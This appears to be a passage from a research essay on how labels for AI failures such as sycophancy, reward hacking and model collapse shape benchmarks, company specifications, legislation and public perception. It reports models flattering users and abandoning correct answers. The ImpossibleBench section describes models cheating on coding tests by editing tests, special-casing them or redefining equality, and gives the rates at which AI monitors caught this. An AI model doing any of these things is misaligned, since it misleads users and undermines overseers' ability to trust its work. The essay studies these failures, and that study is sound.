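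OpenAI had the word "sycophancy" but no test for it in its release process. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published guidelines already prohibited the behaviour, and public tests for it had existed since 2023. Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in the model's tone and style. Perhaps they thought of sycophancy as giving wrong answers to please people and so saw gushing praise as a matter of style, though the post does not give this explanation. OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to the process only after it had withdrawn the update.

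### What the growth followed

Ye and colleagues track proxy measures of attention to the term "sycophancy" over time. They find that academic interest began to rise in 2024, while the largest peaks in public searches came in 2025 and 2026. The April 2025 update therefore cannot have started the rise in academic interest.

The name does not explain the timing of the rise well either. By the beginning of 2024, Cotra's word was more than two years old, and Perez and colleagues had been using it since 2022. If the name were enough, the rise should have come sooner. In the meantime, assistants trained on human feedback had come into wide use and Sharma and colleagues' tests had become available. Both changes came shortly before the rise, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more. The dates do fit Fujimura's account of how routine methods draw people into a field.

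Both lines on the chart also track a word, a weakness that was hard to avoid. "Sycophancy" is ordinary English, and some people who searched for it in 2025 may have read about ChatGPT and wanted to know what the word meant. Others probably searched for "glazing", slang for the same behaviour, and the chart leaves them out. Users had complained about the update without needing the technical term, and OpenAI's first statement called the model "overly flattering or agreeable", adding only that people often described this as sycophantic.

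The incident certainly drew press attention. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, wrote on 30 April that several journalists had contacted him about it. It also became linked to older complaints. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions, and says the update made an existing pattern much worse. The established word probably helped, because it let a reporter or an official connect a few days of strange replies with several years of measurements. But academic work was already growing before April 2025, and nobody has estimated how fast it would have grown without the incident.

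### Specifications and bills

The word appeared in company rules before the incident and in legislation after it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Ye and colleagues quote the version of 8 May 2024, which says that the assistant should not simply agree to everything "like a sycophant". The same document (OpenAI, 2024) told the assistant to "inform, not influence", which meant presenting the facts without trying to change anyone's mind and acknowledging that users can believe what they want. An assistant that followed this advice too eagerly could easily leave a user's mistaken belief uncorrected.

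The version of 12 February 2025 had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* presented as a response to criticism that AI systems agreed too readily. Elsewhere in that version, OpenAI (2025) imagines a user who says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change his mind. Replying that he is entitled to his opinion counts as a violation, and the correct reply makes the case for taxes. A revision on 11 April made the rules stricter by forbidding even white lies, and it referred readers to the section on sycophancy. OpenAI was then preparing the update that broke these rules two weeks later.

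Ye and colleagues report that the main section was still unchanged in September 2025, after the incident. In October OpenAI added a passage on mental health, saying that the assistant should affirm users' emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. In August the company had reported that GPT-5 included changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but a benchmark of open-ended personal advice found that the model was still substantially sycophantic.

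The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, a list of principles for its Claude models, included a rule favoring the reply "least intended to build a relationship with the user". Ye and colleagues treat the rule as an early concern with approval-seeking, though it does not use the word "sycophancy". The January 2026 version tells Claude to avoid being sycophantic and puts this under concern for users' wellbeing. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Training on artificial examples, the remedy proposed in the title of the 2023 paper on false statements, cut the rate for relationships by roughly half in two newer models.

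Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, published in July 2025, shows how the meanings of "sycophancy" merged as the word moved into policy. It describes a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which is Cotra's phrase, especially by being overly flattering or agreeable, which is OpenAI's. The first phrase attributes a purpose to the model, and the second describes its replies. A reader would reasonably assume that both had been established.

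Bills in two American states define sycophancy differently, by its effect on a person. Ye and colleagues list them as proposals in May 2026. California's SB 1119, on companion chatbots and children's safety, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". New York's A10379, on chatbot features for minors, and California's AB 2392, on AI systems that public colleges buy, use similar language. The standard laboratory case, dropping a correct answer about rice production, would probably not qualify. Ye and colleagues object that a regulator would need to know which replies impair autonomy, and the bills do not address that.

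### If it had been called reward hacking

Researchers could reasonably have classed the same behaviour as reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) did this with a related prediction. It expects future systems fine-tuned on human feedback to engage in "situationally-aware reward hacking" once they understand their own circumstances and their rewards are flawed. This is close to Cotra's model that tampers with the sensors. In effect, her idea was split, with work on deliberate exploitation continuing largely under the name reward hacking and the milder behaviour keeping her term, sycophancy.

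Classing sycophancy as reward hacking might have kept the two halves together. Researchers who saw it that way would have expected it to lead to worse behavior, as "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" later found, and would not have needed a paper to make the connection. The label also fits the GPT-4o update, whose problem OpenAI itself attributed to a fault in the reward. Before adding the new thumbs-up signal, engineers who thought in those terms might have asked how a model could exploit it. But they might still have missed the problem, as OpenAI did even though it already knew that each reward signal had its quirks.

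Calling the behaviour "reward hacking" would have made it harder to see in base models. A base model has had no training on human preferences, so when it defers to a claim in the prompt, it is not hacking a training reward. It is hardly cheating on a task either, which is the term's other sense. Researchers might have ignored this deference or looked for a reward that did not exist. This drawback is easy to exaggerate, because "sycophancy" also led people to look at preference training, and some of them tested base models anyway.

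The larger difference is probably in who took part. Ye and colleagues describe experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and worsened their problem-solving. The everyday meaning of sycophancy suggests such experiments, because people know how flattery can affect the person who receives it. "Reward hacking" directs attention to a score inside a training process, which users and legislators never see. It is hard to imagine a bill on companion chatbots for children that forbids reward hacking, or a newspaper reader who would have recognised ChatGPT's behaviour in the phrase.

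## How named failures become benchmarks and what the benchmarks leave out

A name lets people discuss a failure, but a company needs a number to tell whether its new model flatters users more than the old one. Researchers get that number by building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They define the failure, choose a concrete test for it, collect examples and publish scores, and developers then adjust their models until the scores improve. Each step leaves out part of the original idea, but the score keeps the original name, so people who see only the score can easily miss how little of that idea it measures.

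*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one. A model that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line gets no credit, while one that has memorised the answer gets full marks. Most people have a fair idea of what mathematical reasoning is, so they can judge how well the score reflects it. For a newly named AI failure, the benchmark may be the most precise definition available, so there is less to check it against.

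### Seventy papers on one word

Many benchmarks start without an agreed definition. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined the concept they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Benchmarks on alignment, which test for concepts such as "harmlessness", often had this problem. That leaves about 41 percent of the 445 benchmarks with a definition that the reviewers thought was widely agreed. This figure is rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. On the 46 papers that two of them coded, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its concept.

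Ye and colleagues worked out how much definitions of sycophancy differ. They call the problem construct fragmentation, which occurs when studies give one label to behaviours that differ in form, cause or measurement. They searched Google Scholar and three other databases for terms such as "sycophancy" and "language model", and added papers that they or other researchers knew of. They kept 70 papers, published from 2023 to 2026, that used "sycophancy" to describe a model's behaviour and gave a definition, a test or clear examples.

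They sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or through omission, framing or tone. They then divided positions into checkable claims and matters of opinion, and personal responses into those about traits and those about emotions, which gives eight cells.

| What the model responds to | Explicit behaviour | Papers | Implicit behaviour | Papers |
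|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| An opinion | Adopts or endorses the user's view | 30 | Hedges or selects evidence in the user's favour | 16 |
| The user's traits | Praises the user's intelligence, character or work | 12 | Lowers its standards or shows deference | 1 |
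| The user's emotions | Endorses a feeling whether or not the situation warrants it | 11 | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort | 5 |

A paper can appear in several cells. Of the 130 entries, 97 are for explicit behaviour and 101 concern the user's positions. The only paper about implicit responses to traits, by Du and colleagues, proposes a typology of sycophancy and is not tied to a particular benchmark. Most tests, then, concern the case where a model gives up a right answer, which is also the easiest case to score.

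Two of the researchers coded every paper independently. They agreed on 88.3 percent of their decisions, or 0.652 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. They gave the disputed papers to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and adopted its answer wherever it matched one of theirs, which happened for about 80 percent of the disputed decisions. They settled the rest by discussion. Ye and colleagues report that Claude's codes matched the final ones 96.8 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since Claude's answers had settled most of the disputes.

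They also say that the review is not exhaustive. It aimed to cover distinct kinds of behaviour, so its counts don't include every paper. A more important limit is that every paper had to use the word "sycophancy". The review can therefore show how many behaviours the word covers, but it misses studies of those behaviours that don't use it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that Lim and Lee called a behaviour "sycophancy" in the August 2024 version of a preprint and "agreeableness bias" in the October version. Lim and Lee's paper is not among the 70, although the new wording may not be the reason. Researchers who study a chatbot's warmth or its reluctance to criticise may also have used other words, in which case the nearly empty cells overstate how little work there is.

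### What 106 experts count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or a related topic, 47 of whom had written one of the 70 papers. Of the 106, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. This is weaker support than it sounds, because people who choose to study a failure usually think it matters. The researchers also rated 24 short descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

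| Behaviour | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects | 2.13 |
| Selects information to support the user's stated opinion | 1.75 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses deferential language | 0.21 |
| Changes an incorrect answer to a correct one after the user objects | −0.14 |
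| Has a generally positive tone, not directed at the user | −0.64 |

Individual experts disagreed a good deal. Ye and colleagues measured this by reliability, which would be 1 if any one expert's ratings could stand in perfectly for another's. For a single expert it was 0.184, and for the average of all 106 it was 0.960. They take the gap between the two figures as evidence of fragmentation. But a standard formula for averaging k raters, each with reliability r, gives the second figure from the first:

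reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) = (106 × 0.184) ÷ (1 + 105 × 0.184) ≈ 0.96.

Even if single-expert reliability were only 0.05, the average of 106 experts would reach about 0.85. The high figure therefore reflects the size of the panel, and the low figure is the evidence that the experts disagreed. Some of that disagreement may be about the scale rather than the word. An expert who rates everything a point higher than a colleague also lowers single-expert reliability, and five participants said afterwards that they had been unsure what the negative end of the scale meant.

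The disagreement had a pattern. Experts rated behaviour directed at the user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). They recognised behaviour directed at the user as a person mainly when it was explicit (1.15), and rated it near neutral when it was implicit (0.14). This difference was statistically significant (p = .027), but not when Ye and colleagues counted all negative ratings as zero (p = .108). They write in the main text that the primary findings hold however one treats the doubtful responses, but concede in the appendix that this one is sensitive to the choice.

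If the pattern is real, the behaviours that experts hesitate to call sycophantic are largely the ones that few papers test. Researchers may not test these behaviours because they do not consider them sycophancy, or the tests they know may have shaped what they consider sycophancy. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, especially when nearly half the respondents wrote the papers.

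### Most sycophantic and least sycophantic

Two benchmarks show how far a test can depart from the definition behind it. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, define sycophancy as putting agreement with the user ahead of independent reasoning. They ask a model a question about mathematics or medicine, challenge its answer, and check whether the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. According to *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, the challenge comes in four strengths. The mildest contradicts the model, and the others add a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a fabricated citation. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which reuses the procedure, presents each challenge both as a reply in the same conversation and at the start of a new one, so each question produces eight trials.

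The definition mentions independent reasoning, but the test records only whether an answer became right or wrong. *SycEval* reports sycophancy in 58.19 percent of cases. In 43.52 percent of all cases, or about three quarters of those it counts as sycophantic, the model changed to a *correct* answer, which the benchmark labels progressive sycophancy. The surveyed experts, on average, rated this behaviour slightly on the non-sycophantic side of neutral. The label is confusing enough that Ye and colleagues' main text describes progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect objection, although their appendix table describes it correctly.

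There is an argument for counting corrections as sycophancy. In the version used for *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the challenge comes with invented support even when it points to the right answer, so a model that accepts it is right for a bad reason. But the model may be unable to tell that the support is invented, and an objection is some evidence of error even without support. If a model thinks its answer is 60 percent likely to be right, and users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, then after an objection the probability that the answer is right is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 3), or one third, and the model should change its mind. Atwell and colleagues, whose work Ye and colleagues review, accordingly define sycophancy as shifting towards the user further than an ideal reasoner would on the same evidence. Applying this definition requires deciding what an ideal reasoner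 would believe, which in this example depends on the assumption that users object three times as often to wrong answers.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, object that tests like SycEval need a correct answer, which most requests for personal advice don't have. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, is the test of open-ended advice on which GPT-5 later did poorly. It uses 3,027 advice questions with human answers, and 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they were in the wrong. For the advice questions, GPT-4o labels whether each reply validates the user's emotions, uses indirect language, suggests only ways of coping, or accepts the user's framing. For the forum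 posts, Cheng and colleagues check whether a model clears a poster whom the top human comment blamed.

On average, the eight models validated the user's emotions in 76 percent of replies, compared with 22 percent for the human answers, and used indirect language in 87 percent, compared with 20 percent. Although the definition includes the word "excessive", GPT-4o records only whether a reply is validating, so any excess has to be inferred from the comparison with people. If the people who wrote the human answers were unusually blunt, a merely polite model would look sycophantic.

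Ye and colleagues report that SycEval and ELEPHANT give inverted rankings "for the same models", with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. The two benchmarks tested different versions of Gemini. The SycEval abstract lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest sycophancy rate of three assistants, at 62.47 percent. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the lowest average of eight models across the four labels, at 0.61. They also mistakenly say that SycEval tested Flash. The conflict is better supported for GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of the three assistants on SycEval, at 56.71 percent, and was among the most sycophantic on ELEPHANT. However, fewer than six percentage points separate the top and bottom assistants on SycEval, and most of what it counts as sycophancy is a model correcting a wrong answer.

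Gemini's good result on ELEPHANT may also partly reflect a tendency to blame people. When the models had to answer the forum posts with a bare verdict, Gemini had the lowest rate of clearing people the forum had blamed, at 18 percent, but the highest rate of blaming people the forum had cleared, at 47 percent. A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score on this measure of sycophancy, and a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score on SycEval. Cheng and colleagues published both error rates, so readers can see the problem, but a ranking of the least sycophantic models does not show it.

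### Remedies that improve the score

Problems like this become more serious when developers try to improve a score. Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for direct advice, even if critical. When Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave only a verdict, this reduced the share of blameworthy people the model cleared from 34 to 8 percent, which looks like a cure for sycophancy. But the share of blameless people it condemned rose from 38 to 77 percent. The forum had blamed the writers of half the 4,000 posts, so the model's errors rose from about 1,440 (680 wrongly cleared and 760 wrongly blamed) to about 1,700 (160 and 1,540). The added sentence mostly made Llama 4 Scout harsher, but it worked better for GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

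A remedy can also fix one behaviour and leave another that goes by the same name. Ye and colleagues' review cites a study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the review, that tested whether agreement and praise are separable inside a model. The researchers gave models controlled examples with and without each behaviour and subtracted the average internal activity in one group from that in the other. For each behaviour, the difference gave them a direction, a pattern of activity that they could strengthen or weaken while the model ran. Agreement with false claims and praise of the user had different directions, and the researchers could change one behaviour without changing the other. Training a model to stand by its facts could therefore leave its flattery untouched. The review also includes a study that treats sycophancy as a single trait with one direction, so the result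 may depend partly on which examples researchers group together.

Separating the behaviours also changes how we expect a remedy to affect users. Ye and colleagues describe experiments with 3,285 people in which Rathje and colleagues compared validating language with one-sided selection of facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think better of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer who removed only the validating language might make the model less pleasant without reducing its effect on people's opinions.

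A benchmark can miss the behaviour entirely. According to *FIGS*, a model that gives the right answer and then praises the user without cause passes SycEval, because SycEval scores only correctness. SycEval also stops after one challenge. In Anthropic's study of its users' conversations, sycophancy appeared in 18 percent of those with user pushback and 9 percent of the rest. Pushback may lead to sycophancy, but users may also push back in conversations that are already going badly.

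Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, examined what a pass-or-fail result leaves out. He gave 350 adversarial prompts to eight versions of Gemini, and a judging model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. Whether a reply refused or complied explained only 29 percent of the variation in its sycophancy score. Keough attributes this mainly to the many prompts that asked for nothing harmful, where a refusal would have made no sense. The same model assigned both scores, so the result shows that they differ, but not that a person reading the replies would find them sycophantic.

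Batzner and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole field. They identify five ways of measuring sycophancy: giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, contradicting an image, and having another model judge the replies. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. One employed crowdworkers, but to rate the models' overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who do not ask people use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". Some later work has studied people's perceptions. Rehani and colleagues, for example, developed a rating scale and found that perceived sycophancy has three components (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), which people dislike to different degrees.

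The recommendation makes most sense for praise and tone, where the effect depends on how the user takes them. It is less convincing for medical answers, because a patient who talks a model out of correct advice may be harmed without feeling flattered. It would be odd to score that failure by asking the patient.

### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers have had the same trouble with *model collapse*, the deterioration of AI models trained on the output of earlier models, although this term has more mathematics behind it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 prominent papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under some, collapse means that the model's error on real data rises. Under others, it means that the learned distribution changes shape, for example by losing variety or rare cases, or that additional data becomes less useful. Many of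 the papers never stated a definition, and some changed definitions partway through.

Two groups read the same graph in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator for several generations on a mixture that included synthetic images. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they implicitly defined it as any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took collapse to mean error that grows without limit, so they thought the graph was better evidence that models can avoid collapse.

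The mathematics can hide a change of definition. Shumailov and colleagues begin their 2023 paper by defining collapse as losing rare cases or blurring distinct groups of data together. They then prove a result about a simple bell curve. Draw n points from a curve with variance σ², estimate the mean and variance from them, draw n new points from the estimated curve, and repeat. Each estimate of the mean is off by a small random amount, and the errors accumulate:

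average squared distance of the mean from its true value after t generations = tσ² ÷ n.

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the average squared distance is 10 after 1,000 generations, and it keeps growing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because rare cases disappear or groups blur. A reader who accepted the opening definitions could easily attribute the result to the wrong cause.

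Even the finding that error grows holds only on average. In a single run, the estimated variance almost always shrinks towards zero eventually, and the mean settles as its steps shrink too. The average error grows endlessly because of a few runs in which the variance happens to increase. This matters because a developer trains a model once, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues. That paper adds a new definition based on what happens in a single run. *Context Collapse* (2026) also prefers results about single runs, and uses two of the eight definitions it cites from Schaeffer and colleagues.

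Schaeffer and colleagues wanted authors to say which definition they were using, not to choose a single one for the field. These two papers do say which they use, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition.

Schaeffer and colleagues also blame the term for turning several technical questions into one oversimplified threat, which newspapers compared to inbreeding. They argue that the most catastrophic results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all earlier data in each generation, and that likelier harms, such as the loss of rare data, have received too little attention. Their annotations support the first point better than the second, because they count definitions in papers, not the attention each harm received.

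### What a narrow test can teach

The best case for narrow benchmarks comes from tests for cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models exploit the tests that are supposed to check their code. Researchers usually search models' work for cheats, as METR's testers did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and then decide how to score them. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of those decisions by changing one detail in two existing programming benchmarks, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin in CoinRun. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions call for a function that returns 2, for example, a test might require 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passes has cheated.

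GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks in one version of SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix faults in real software, and on 2.9 percent in the corresponding version of LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often it had been called, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

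Because the score was cheap and unambiguous, Zhong and colleagues could try remedies one at a time.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording of the prompt instead of the loosest | GPT-5 fell from 92 to 1 percent on a version of LiveCodeBench | o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest wording |
| Hiding the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Models also did worse on the original, honest tasks |
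| Letting the model stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 fell from 54 to 9 percent on a version of SWE-bench | Much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1 |

They also tested AI monitors, which read other models' work, on transcripts in which they knew the model had cheated. The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on the more complex SWE-bench ones. All of these results required a definition of reward hacking narrow enough to score, and a developer could act on several of them immediately.

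The same argument supports some of the work on sycophancy. Experts rated abandoning a correct answer after an objection as the most sycophantic behaviour, so the 44 papers on explicit errors of this kind covered the clearest case. That is a sensible place to start in a new field. Tests of subtler behaviour, such as ELEPHANT's, have to rely on a model's judgement and a human baseline, both of which are open to challenge.

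ImpossibleBench also misses failed attempts to cheat, because it counts a model as cheating only when it passes the tests. Every task is impossible, so the benchmark does not measure how often models cheat when an honest solution exists. Some passes may also not be cheating. A language model wrote the altered tests, and Zhong and colleagues could not check them all equally well. They discarded the SWE-bench tests that an ordinary or empty solution could pass, but had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tests. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that passed was still obeying part of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues used the strictest prompt, not this one, for their main results.

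A narrow test's score becomes misleading when it is given a broad name. If a company had to report GPT-5's "reward hacking rate", it could cite ImpossibleBench for either 76 percent or 2.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues call their measure a cheating rate, say exactly what it counts, and use neither "reward hacking" nor "specification gaming" in their abstract. This makes the score harder to misread, but people searching for those terms are less likely to find the paper.

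## Experiments on how labels change perception and judgement

A broad name for a narrow test misleads readers only if they infer more from the name than the test supports. Psychologists can test for effects like this by giving everyone the same facts and randomly assigning the word each person sees.

### Learning a category with and without its name

Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007), in *Language is not Just for Talking*, tested whether a name helps people learn a category even when it adds no information. Students imagined exploring another planet and learned which aliens to approach and which to avoid. The 16 aliens belonged to two kinds, one of which had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head. After each choice, a bell or a buzz indicated whether it was right. Some students then also saw a nonsense word for the alien, "leebish" or "grecious". These students learned faster,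 even though they could already work out the alien's category from the sound.

In a second experiment, with 75 students, written and spoken labels both helped, but a nonverbal cue (a movement up or down to show where on the planet the alien lived) did not. The cues had a medium-sized effect on the speed of learning (partial eta squared of 0.07), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in scores left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. If this carried over to AI, an engineer who knew the term "reward hacking" would learn to tell a hack from a merely poor solution faster than one who had seen the same examples without the term.

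Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults aged 22 to 78, and labels did not speed up learning. Over the whole session, people who got labels chose correctly about 1.5 percentage points more often than people who did not. Those who heard the label scored 4.6 points higher than those with no cue, and those who read it scored 3.9 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

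Kaicher's code treats each person's nine scores, one per block of trials, as if they came from nine different people. This overstates the certainty of differences between groups and makes the test of learning speed less sensitive. However, the statistic for learning speed would have to be about ten times larger to reach significance, so a corrected analysis is unlikely to make the effect significant. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) also reports a failed online replication, but this appears to be the same experiment and should not count as a second failure. The replication had 19 people per group, an older sample and no supervision, so it doesn't prove the original result wrong, but it does make that result a poor foundation for claims about how researchers learn.

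*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* suggests why labels might help in one setting and not in another. In its computational model, a word leads learners to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds learning if the category is of that kind and slows it otherwise. On this account, the label "reward hacking" would help a newcomer with failures caused by a flawed reward and hinder them with cheating that has another cause. But this is a model, and one of the results it explains is the 2007 finding that is now in doubt.

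### Medical names and everyday names

A name might affect how seriously people take a failure even if it does little to help them recognise it. Medicine is a convenient place to test this because many conditions have both a technical name and an everyday one. In *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008) asked 52 undergraduates to rate 16 conditions. Eight had technical names that had become popular only in the previous ten years, such as "erectile dysfunction disorder" for impotence. The other eight had long had both names in common use, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack". No student saw both names for the same condition.

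| Conditions | What students judged | Technical name | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently renamed | Seriousness, from 1 to 10 | 4.95 | 3.77 |
| Recently renamed | Whether it is a disease, from 1 to 4 | 2.47 | 1.83 |
| Recently renamed | Expected cases among 1,000 students in a year | 68 | 122 |
| Established | Seriousness, from 1 to 10 | 6.46 | 6.90 |
| Established | Whether it is a disease, from 1 to 4 | 2.51 | 2.67 |

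Technical names made the recently renamed conditions seem more serious and rarer. A new term for an AI failure could plausibly do the same, which would help advocates who want the failure taken seriously but make it sound less common than it is. Technical names made the established conditions seem slightly less serious, so technical language doesn't always make a problem seem more serious. Students may have been less sure what "cerebrovascular accident" meant than what a stroke was.

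Young and colleagues also gave some of the students a short description of each condition, covering its symptoms and how common it was. For the recently renamed conditions, the description lowered the average seriousness rating from 5.25 to 3.47, a bigger change than the name produced. The description did not significantly reduce the name's effect, but with about 26 students in each group, the study could easily have missed some reduction.

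A label can also make a condition seem less real. In the three experiments of *Label matters*, people read about someone with symptoms of depression, and the word "depression" made them less inclined to think the person had an actual medical condition, even when a doctor had made the diagnosis. This may be partly because "depression" is also an everyday word for low mood. "Sycophancy" could have the same weakness, since a reader might take it to mean only that a chatbot has bad manners.

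### Ten words for one kind of system

The experiments closest to the subject of AI test labels for the systems themselves. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned each of 397 people one of ten terms that researchers had used in studies of automated decision-making. They gave no further description and asked about six properties of the system.

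| Property | Variation in ratings explained by the term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44 percent | "Computer program" more familiar than "artificial intelligence" |
| Tangibility | 36 percent | "Robot" more tangible than "artificial intelligence" |
| Competence | 18 percent | "Decision support system" less competent than "artificial intelligence" |
| Controllability | 14 percent | "Computer" more controllable than "artificial intelligence" |
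| Human-likeness | 14 percent | "Artificial intelligence" more human-like than "technical system" |
| Complexity | 11 percent | "Artificial intelligence" more complex than "automated system" |

The two largest effects are the least surprising. Participants had only the word to go on, and because people have seen computers and can picture a robot, they may have imagined different things. The 14 percent for human-likeness is more relevant to AI failures, because critics often say that a name makes a system sound like a person.

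Langer and colleagues also asked the same people whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, no term's rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14, although the study was too small to rule out differences of about twice that. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with humans may lead people to lump all machines together as "not a human".

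In a second study, 622 people read a short story in which a manager or a system either assigned an employee maintenance work or evaluated his performance. Langer and colleagues varied the word for the system among six terms and asked how fair the decision was and how much people trusted it. For performance evaluation, which the analysis used as its baseline, "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" got better ratings on both questions than "artificial intelligence". "Sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings of any term for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning work. A seven-item measure of procedural justice showed no effect of the term.

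The story came from an earlier study by Lee, which used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between the algorithm and a human manager when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term could decide whether a replication succeeds. That is possible, but each combination of term and task had only about 45 people, and one term can reach significance while another just misses it even if the two hardly differ. Lee's result did not replicate even with Lee's own word, which suggests that chance or a change in the participants played some part.

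### The experiment on AI failures

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives everyone the same description of an AI failure, varies its name, and measures how researchers or the public respond. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, could be mistaken for one because it categorised people's reactions to three kinds of error. Complete or future loss of trust appeared in 17.5 percent of reactions to hallucinations and 9.2 percent of reactions to factual errors, while 40 percent of reactions to biased answers called the error minor. But the errors themselves differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of what the chatbot did.

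A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could take the assistant that changed its correct answer about rice production to India, describe it identically to everyone, and call the behaviour "sycophancy", "reward hacking" or nothing. They could then ask machine learning researchers what they would try first. The difficulty is finding enough of them. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two labels at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number of people needed for each label is roughly

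7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who would, for example, propose changing the reward. If the shares are 40 and 50 percent, each label needs about 384 people. If they are 40 and 60 percent, it needs about 94. Ye and colleagues' survey of sycophancy researchers had 106 respondents in all, so a survey of that size would reliably detect only very large effects.

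Even a clear result would describe a judgement that takes a few minutes and has no consequences for the participant. Langer and colleagues' participants spent about eight minutes on the first study and four on the second. Someone choosing a research project reads papers, talks to a supervisor and looks for funding, and may well forget a word's connotations after a month of working on what it refers to. The effect may instead grow, if a few early choices attract others as Fujimura described for cancer research. The experiments cannot show whether the effect fades or grows. A funder could get somewhat closer to real research choices by sending out the same call for proposals under two names, assigned at random, and comparing the proposals, because applicants would have to live with their decisions.

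### The dispute over "hallucination"

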